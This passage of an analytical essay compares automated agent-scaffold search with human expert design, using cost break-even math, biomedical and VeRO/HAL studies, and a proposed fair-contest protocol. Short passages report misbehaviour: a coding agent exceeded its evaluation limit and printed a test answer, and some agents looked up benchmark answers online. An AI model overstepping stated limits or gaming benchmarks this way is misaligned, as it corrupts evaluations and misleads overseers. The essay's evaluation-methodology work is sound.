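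El and colleagues set the design cost of the hand-built library at zero. This is correct for a user who can copy chain-of-thought or debate from a published paper, but a user who copies a published discovered scaffold has no search cost either. The result can't be used to compare design effort, because the zero leaves out the time people spent inventing and testing the hand-built designs.

A general rule needs a design cost on both sides. Let C be the design cost of the discovered scaffold, c its cost per query and a its accuracy. Let H, h and b be the same quantities for the hand-built scaffold. After n queries, the discovered scaffold has cost C + nc and given na correct answers. The costs per correct answer are equal when

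(C + nc)/(na) = (H + nh)/(nb).

Multiplying both sides by n gives

(C + nc)/a = (H + nh)/b,

and solving for n gives the break-even point:

n = (bC − aH)/(ah − bc).

Design costs dominate for the first few queries, so the search leads if C/a is less than H/b. After very many queries, design costs hardly matter, and the search leads if c/a is less than h/b. A break-even point exists only when the search leads in one of these comparisons and trails in the other.

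In this example, a search costs $300 and produces a scaffold with 78% accuracy, while a hand-built scaffold has 60% accuracy and costs $0.010 per query. The table shows when the search has the lower cost per correct answer.

| Human design cost | Discovered scaffold at $0.012 per query | Discovered scaffold at $0.015 per query |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | after 300,000 queries | never |
| $200 (2 hours at $100) | after 40,000 queries | never |
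| $4,000 (40 hours at $100) | from the first query | up to about 2.45 million queries |

At $0.012 per query, the search leads from the start if the human design cost more than bC/a, or about $231, which is less than two and a half hours of work for an engineer at $100 an hour. At $0.015 per query, the discovered scaffold costs more to run per correct answer than the human design, so it leads only until that extra cost outweighs the savings from spending $300 on search instead of $4,000 on human work.

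The same reasoning changes how to read El and colleagues' result. On DROP, the discovered scaffold scored 72.6 and the best hand-built one 64.8, so the search is ahead from the first question if the human design cost more than 64.8/72.6, or 89%, of what the search cost. On MMLU the figure is 93%. If their search cost about $300, like the original, three hours of human design at $100 an hour would have reversed their conclusion on both benchmarks. Where they found that the search never pays off, a human design cost above C·b/a would mean that it does pay off, up to a certain number of questions.

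However, their search started with the seven hand-built designs in its archive, so its cost should arguably include theirs. If H is counted on both sides, the search in the invented example leads from the first query only when H is above bC/(a − b), or $1,000.

The number of queries also has a practical limit. A company that handles 1,000 queries a day would need 300 days to reach 300,000, and by then it may have switched to a model that needs a different scaffold.

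### What is a correct answer worth?

Cost per correct answer is a sensible measure when a reliable test can identify wrong answers, because the user can discard them and pay for more attempts. El and colleagues say their analysis best suits such cases. Without such a test, a wrong answer may cost far more than the fraction of a cent spent producing it.

Suppose each correct answer is worth v dollars to the user. The discovered scaffold's extra profit per query is (a − b)v − (c − h). In the first example, with c = $0.012 and a free hand-built design, that is 0.18v − $0.002. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents, the extra profit is 1.6 cents per query, and the $300 search pays for itself after 18,750 queries instead of 300,000. If a correct answer is worth a dollar, the search pays for itself after about 1,700.

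A search can therefore be a good investment even when its cost per correct answer never falls below the human design's. If each query costs $0.015 and each correct answer is worth 10 cents, the search in the table's first row breaks even after about 23,000 queries instead of "never".

### Months of expert work against two days of compute

Few studies state how much human work went into the design that a search beat. *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* (Wang, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025) does. Its agents improved image-analysis software instead of scaffolds for language models, but the comparison is similar. The image model stays fixed, and the agents and human experts each write the code that prepares the images and cleans up the model's output.

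The comparison used three existing tools. Polaris finds fluorescent spots that mark single molecules, Cellpose outlines cells, and MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, in this case photographs of skin. The human baseline was the official code written by each tool's developers. A simple agent built on GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of functions, tested them on 25 to 100 labelled images and tried again. It tested 60 pairs per run, with 20 runs per tool.

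The last column below covers the ten best candidates from each run, 200 per tool. Each tool has its own scoring scale.

| Tool | Expert code | Simple agent | Top candidates that beat the expert code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 0.841 | 0.867 | 10.5% |
| Cellpose | 0.402 | 0.409 | 80.5% |
| MedSAM | 0.820 | 0.971 | 95.5% |

Wang and colleagues put the agent's work at one to two days of compute time and the experts' at weeks to months. The agent's scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers selected 15 candidates on the validation images and reported the best of the 15 test scores. As the last column shows, nearly every leading candidate beat the experts with MedSAM, so that win doesn't depend on picking the best test score. With Polaris, about nine in ten did not, and a user without the test images could easily have picked a worse function than the official one. With Cellpose,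 the agent won on all four random splits of the data, but by an average of only 0.003.

The estimate of human effort is much less certain than "weeks to months" suggests. The supplement to the conference version, *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* (2026), bases it on the tools' commit histories, which record dates, not hours. It gives the duration of work on Polaris's preparation code as six months, but the dates it lists, 29 May and 15 September 2021, are three and a half months apart. At 10 to 60 minutes each, the range used for Aider earlier, the 12 commits in that period would represent only 2 to 12 hours of work, though that excludes time spent on unsaved experiments. Cellpose's preparation code changed over more than three years, alongside the model itself. MedSAM has no public history of this work, so the evidence of effort is the 255 lines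 of code.

The two sides also had different goals. MedSAM's developers wrote code for several kinds of image, including CT and MR scans, whereas the agent could fit its code to 25 skin images. A later test on X-rays supports this explanation. The agent scored 0.880 and the expert code 0.750, but the agent scored only 0.757 when its prompt included the experts' functions. Wang and colleagues think the agent scored lower with those functions because the experts had designed them for several kinds of image, not for X-rays specifically.

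With Polaris, by contrast, the agent's score rose from 0.867 to 0.929, the best result for that tool, when the prompt included the experts' function for cleaning up the output. On its own, the agent tended to choose a poor value for one detection threshold, and the expert function led it to better ones. The effort behind the 0.929 therefore includes the experts' time as well as the agent's.

The study is good evidence that a search can adapt a general tool to a new dataset with few resources, and the developers of one tool accepted agent-written functions into their official code. The study is weak evidence about equal effort, because nobody gave the developers the same labelled images and two days to adapt their own code. *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026), which used a coding agent to develop medical-imaging models, acknowledges a similar gap, the lack of a comparison with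 human-developed baselines on an equal compute budget.

### Plotting performance against budget

Researchers can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting a curve for each side. The horizontal axis shows how much the side has spent, in hours for people and dollars for the search, and the vertical axis shows the held-out score of the design it would submit at that point. Readers can then convert hours to dollars at their own rate without repeating the experiment, because a change in wages only stretches the human curve horizontally.

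Researchers have long used such curves in the search for hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that people choose before training a model. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) plotted the best result against the number of settings tried, and found that random choices could match or beat a systematic grid with a small fraction of the computation. Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that random search was also competitive with leading methods in neural architecture search, where programs design the layers of a network. In both fields, a complicated search could look impressive when no one had compared it with a simple search given the same budget.

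If one candidate in ten beats the human design and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k candidates beats it is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. That is 41% for five candidates and 88% for twenty. At $6 per candidate, these searches cost $30 and $120. The real chances are lower when scores are noisy, because the search may fail to pick out the better candidate.

Gideoni and colleagues plotted such a curve for their mathematical problems, showing the chance that each of their two simple methods matches or beats ShinkaEvolve at budgets up to $20. Both simple methods compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget, but their advantage was greatest at the start, because ShinkaEvolve edits existing programs and starts slowly. A comparison that stopped after the first few dollars would have made ShinkaEvolve look worse than it is.

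The vertical axis should show held-out scores because a larger budget can make a design worse. Wang and colleagues saw this when they added automatic tuning of numerical settings to the Polaris agent. The tuning ran every five rounds, with 24 trials for each of the three best functions.

| Amount of tuning | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.733 | 0.877 |
| Half as often | 0.702 | 0.890 |
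| Half as many trials | 0.718 | 0.910 |

The full budget looked best on the 95 validation images but was the worst of the three on the test images, because the extra tuning had fitted the settings to the validation images.

The performance curves of people and programs can also cross, so the winner can depend on when the comparison stops. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from 2024, human experts had eight hours per task. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the experts consistently led a simple agent after about two hours. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the crossing point has probably moved, but a scaffold contest that gave each side only an hour could still favour the search by ending before the curves cross.

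## How would a fair contest be run?

To plot a curve for each side, researchers would have to give people and an automated search the same scaffold to improve and the same budget. No study since 2025 appears to have done this. The experiment would be expensive, but much of the software for it already exists.

### Five arms, one starting point

The contest needs five arms, meaning groups that work under different conditions.

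| Arm | What it does | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teams | read failed runs and edit the scaffold by hand | how far people get |
| Automated search | edits the scaffold in a loop, using scores and traces | whether a program gets further |
| Experts with search | edit by hand and run searches whenever they like | whether the combination does better |
| Random sampling | asks a model for many scaffolds without showing it any results, then keeps the best scorer | whether the search learns from feedback |
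| Seed with test-time scaling | leaves the scaffold alone and makes repeated attempts at each task | whether redesign beats extra attempts |

All five arms use the same base model at the same reasoning setting, the same seed agent, the same tools and the same search tasks. They also have the same inference limit per task, for example five times what the seed uses in one attempt. The last arm uses its whole limit on attempts and must choose among them without the hidden tests, as a deployed agent would. The seed should be a good agent, such as mini-SWE-agent, so that no arm improves its score just by adding basic editing tools.

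The design budget limits both the number of scored runs on the search tasks and the money spent on design work. Each run returns a score and a full trace. The money pays the experts or buys model calls for the search. Three reasonable stopping points would be $400, $1,600 and $4,000 of design work, or 4, 16 and 40 hours at $100 an hour, with 500, 2,000 and 5,000 scored runs. Every team and every search submits its best scaffold at each point, and the organisers keep the held-out scores secret until the end. They also log hours and tokens separately.

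### What VeRO and HAL already provide

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system for testing how well coding agents improve other agents. The system saves every edit as a separate version, runs the evaluations itself and rejects any request that would exceed the budget. It normally selects the winning version on validation data and uses the test set only to evaluate the initial agent and the final winner.

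A fair contest must enforce its rules, not just state them. In one experiment, Ursekar and colleagues told Claude Code the rules but did not enforce them. While checking how the dataset was organised, it printed a test question and its correct answer. It also ran nine evaluations on the training questions when the limit was eight. People under pressure to win might make the same mistakes, so the expert teams should work under the same enforced limits.

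The main VeRO study compared eight optimizers on five benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the base model and three runs for each combination. The best optimizer raised the average score from 50% to 61%. Nearly all of its gain came from three benchmarks on which agents use tools. On customer-service tasks, for example, the score rose from 38% to 55%. Scores on GPQA and MATH hardly changed under any optimizer. The gain on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, is probably inflated, because the study used the same 87 questions to select the winner and to report its score.

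A further experiment gives a good reason to compare results at several budgets. On the customer-service tasks, the held-out score rose from 41.2% with two evaluations to 52.8% with 32. On GAIA, it rose from 11.9% with two to 19.5% with eight, then fell to 17.0% with 32. That fall is about two questions, so it may be luck, but the evaluations beyond eight clearly did not help much.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tracks running costs by recording the tokens and price of every model call. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Token counts and prices can give different results. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks by tokens, but on only one by dollars. Prices also change quickly, and the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.

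HAL's logs showed problems that were not visible in the scores. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online, and one customer-service scaffold contained examples from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice. Organisers should therefore run the final tests of all five arms over the same few days, in random order.

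| Requirement | VeRO | HAL |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model and seed | yes | same models, but finished scaffolds instead of a seed |
| Equal feedback during design | yes, enforced | no design phase |
| Separate tasks for selection and final test | on four of five benchmarks | no design phase |
| Budget or cost in dollars and tokens | limits evaluation calls only | yes, for running the agent |
| Repeated searches | three per combination | no design phase |
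| Human designers at work | no | no |

Ursekar and colleagues list the lack of a human baseline among VeRO's main limitations. Adding one would be fairly easy technically, since a person can edit a code repository and request evaluations through the same system.

### Four rules to settle in advance

In the expert arm, a workable compromise is to let coding assistants write code and summarise traces, charge their cost to the design budget, and require a person to decide which version to test next. An assistant that can edit the scaffold and run the tests is close to an automated search, so without some limit the contest could end up comparing two searches. A ban would keep the arm purely human, but professional developers use assistants every day, and the contest would then test a way of working that many of them have given up. The experts in the third arm would have no such restriction on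 their use of assistants.

The choice of experts depends on what the organisers want to learn. The makers of leading scaffolds would be the hardest opponents, but there are few of them, and they may already have tuned their work to similar tasks. Ordinary agent developers would better show what a company would gain by replacing its engineers' work with a search. They are also the practical choice, since the contest needs many teams. The organisers could recruit people who have built an agent that others use, and assign them at random to the two expert arms. Each team should also be able to question a specialist in the subject, because Schulhoff's prompt for detecting entrapment went wrong on a point that clinicians could have explained.

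The fairest rule is to leave out the work of building a general search tool if its developers froze it before the organisers chose the tasks, and to count every hour that anyone spends adapting it afterwards. There is a reasonable case for counting the building work too, since it can take far longer than the search, but the same tool can serve hundreds of tasks, and nobody proposes to count the experts' years of training. Adapting the tool includes choosing its instructions, so anyone who tries several sets and enters the best has tuned the search by hand. When Ursekar and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for the optimizer in VeRO, detailed guidance with a catalogue of design patterns worked best for a simple agent, while minimal instructions worked best for a more elaborate one.

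The last rule, on copying public scaffolds, could determine the result by itself. In HarnessOpt-Bench, which builds on VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues also ran five public scaffolds on the held-out tasks with the same base models. The search scores below are calculated from the share of the seed's failures that each search removed.

| Task | Seed | Best of ten optimizers | Best of five public scaffolds |
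|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents (OfficeQA) | 34.1% | about 76% | 73.4% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Research in a fixed collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | 46.2% | about 72% | 70.1% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 0% | 49% | 50.8% (OpenHands) |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1% | about 46% | 60.7% (OpenCode) |

The differences in the first three rows are within the benchmark's own estimate of noise. On Terminal-Bench, an engineer who just installed OpenCode would have beaten every optimizer by about 15 points or more, although that test has only 36 tasks. Five of the ten optimizers were running inside OpenCode. The effort was not equal, because the public scaffolds had long histories and the optimizers started from a deliberately basic seed.

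Letting designers copy public scaffolds matches real practice, since few engineers start from nothing, but forbidding it gives a cleaner test of design. For that reason, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* switched off the part of Agentic Harness Engineering that searches for public scaffolds. A compromise is to give all the designers the same frozen library of public scaffolds, block the open web, and enter the library's best scaffold unchanged as an extra reference. Beating that reference would show that the designer had added something.

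### How many tasks?

If two arms attempted different tasks, a standard approximation for the number of tasks that each arm needs is

n = 16 · p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the success rate and d is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a 5-point difference near 70% accuracy,

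n = 16 × 0.7 × 0.3/0.05² ≈ 1,340.

The contest can manage with fewer, because all the arms attempt the same tasks. A task that both scaffolds solve, or both fail, doesn't help to separate them. If q is the share of tasks that exactly one of the two solves, the approximation becomes

n = 7.85 · q/d².

With q at one fifth, that is about 630 shared tasks.

Disagreement on one fifth of tasks is realistic for a scaffold and an edited version of it. When Ursekar and colleagues used VeRO to improve Terminus-KIRA with Claude Haiku 4.5, each of the three resulting versions changed the outcome on 12 to 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Scaffolds by different designers may disagree more often. *ReCreate* reports that all five human designs it tested solved only 52 of the 184 issues that at least one of them solved. If two scaffolds disagree on 30% of tasks, the contest needs about 940 tasks.

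By the same formulas, a test with 89 tasks can reliably detect a difference of about 13 points if both scaffolds attempt the same tasks, or 19 points if each attempts a separate set of 89. Agentic Harness Engineering's 5.1-point lead over Codex is well below both figures. A difference that small can still be real, but a test of this size would usually miss it.

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs. If half of the variance in the difference between two scaffolds came from luck in individual runs and half from the tasks, five attempts per task would cut the requirement from 630 tasks to about 380, but each scaffold would need about 1,900 runs instead of 630. When suitable tasks are available, it is more efficient to add tasks than attempts.

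Finding suitable tasks is hard. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has 642 tasks, which is just enough, but they are public and some models already solve more than 95% of them. The organisers would probably have to write new tasks or take them from private repositories, and keep them away from the designers and the companies that train models.

### Why one team and one search are not enough

Testing two scaffolds on even 10,000 tasks would show only which of those two is better. A different team might have built a much better one, and running the same search again might have returned a different one. In the VeRO study, one optimizer's three runs on the customer-service tasks averaged 51%, and the best reached 72%, so the other two must have averaged just over 40%, compared with 38% for the seed. A paper based on one run could have reported a gain of 34 points or almost no gain.

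Suppose the true quality of the scaffolds has a standard deviation of 4 points among teams and also among searches. The difference between one team and one search then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, before any noise from the test. Detecting a 5-point average difference with 80% power takes about

2 × 7.85 × 4²/5² ≈ 10

teams and 10 searches. If the standard deviation is 8 points, it takes 40 of each.

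Some studies repeat the tests of a finished design, but a fair contest needs to repeat the search that found it. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) gives three search methods roughly equal computation and tests each winning design three more times, but it runs each search only once per setting. The extra tests show how much one design's score varies, but not how good a design the search would find if it were run again. Jiang and colleagues calculate 95% intervals for the difference between two methods by repeatedly drawing random sets of test tasks. This accounts for the choice of tasks, and a contest could use the same method if it also drew random sets of teams and searches.

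With ten entries in each of the four designing arms, the contest would have 40 in total. Vals AI reports a cost of $0.35 per task for mini-SWE-agent with Muse Spark 1.1, which gives a rough idea of the expense.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design work | 40 entries × $4,000 | $160,000 |
| Scored runs during design | 40 × 5,000 × $0.35 | $70,000 |
| Final tests at three budgets | 40 × 3 × 630 × $0.35 | about $26,000 |

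The total is about $256,000, nearly 12 times the estimated cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench. It excludes the cost of writing the tasks, and scaffolds that use the whole inference limit would cost more to run. Automated entries might spend far less than their allowance. In the Terminus-KIRA experiment, the optimizer's model calls cost about $3 per search, while one pass over the 89 tasks cost about $180. If money were left over, the search could be restarted several times, but the restarts would have to share the same allowance of scored runs.

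### The nearest trials so far

In one task from RE-Bench, an older benchmark, people and AI agents both had to build a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in Rust. This setup is a useful model for the expert arm, but the agents that competed are now two years out of date, and one task can't support a general conclusion.

*AGL-SKILL* (2026) gives coding agents fixed dollar budgets to improve an agent that runs on GPT-5.4 mini. Its table of held-out scores includes a row called "Human skill", presumably for instructions that a person wrote. The coding agents' average score is higher than that row's on all five benchmarks. On LiveMath, a set of mathematics problems, they average 64.9%, compared with 28.8% for "Human skill".

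However, the two sides started from different baselines. On LiveMath, the unmodified agent scores 14.7% in the baseline listed with the human result and 26.1% in the baseline listed for the coding agents. Relative to their own baselines, the human-written instructions gained 23.8 points on OfficeQA, slightly more than the coding agents' 21.7. On household tasks, the human-written instructions scored 16 points below the baseline. Anyone who tested them against the baseline would have seen the drop, so that result is weak evidence of what a person could do with the same feedback as the agents.

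*MLExpert* (2026) has rules that a human team could adopt almost unchanged. Several optimizers improve a scaffold for GPT-4.1-nano on the 2025 AIME, starting from the same single-call seed, with the same tools and a four-hour limit. Each submits one frozen scaffold, which is then tested on the 2023, 2024 and 2026 competitions. Scaffolds can make up to ten model calls per problem, so they may still use different amounts of inference, and three of the finished ones average between 3.5 and 8.7 calls. The test also has only 90 problems, and the model may have seen the 2023 and 2024 ones in training.
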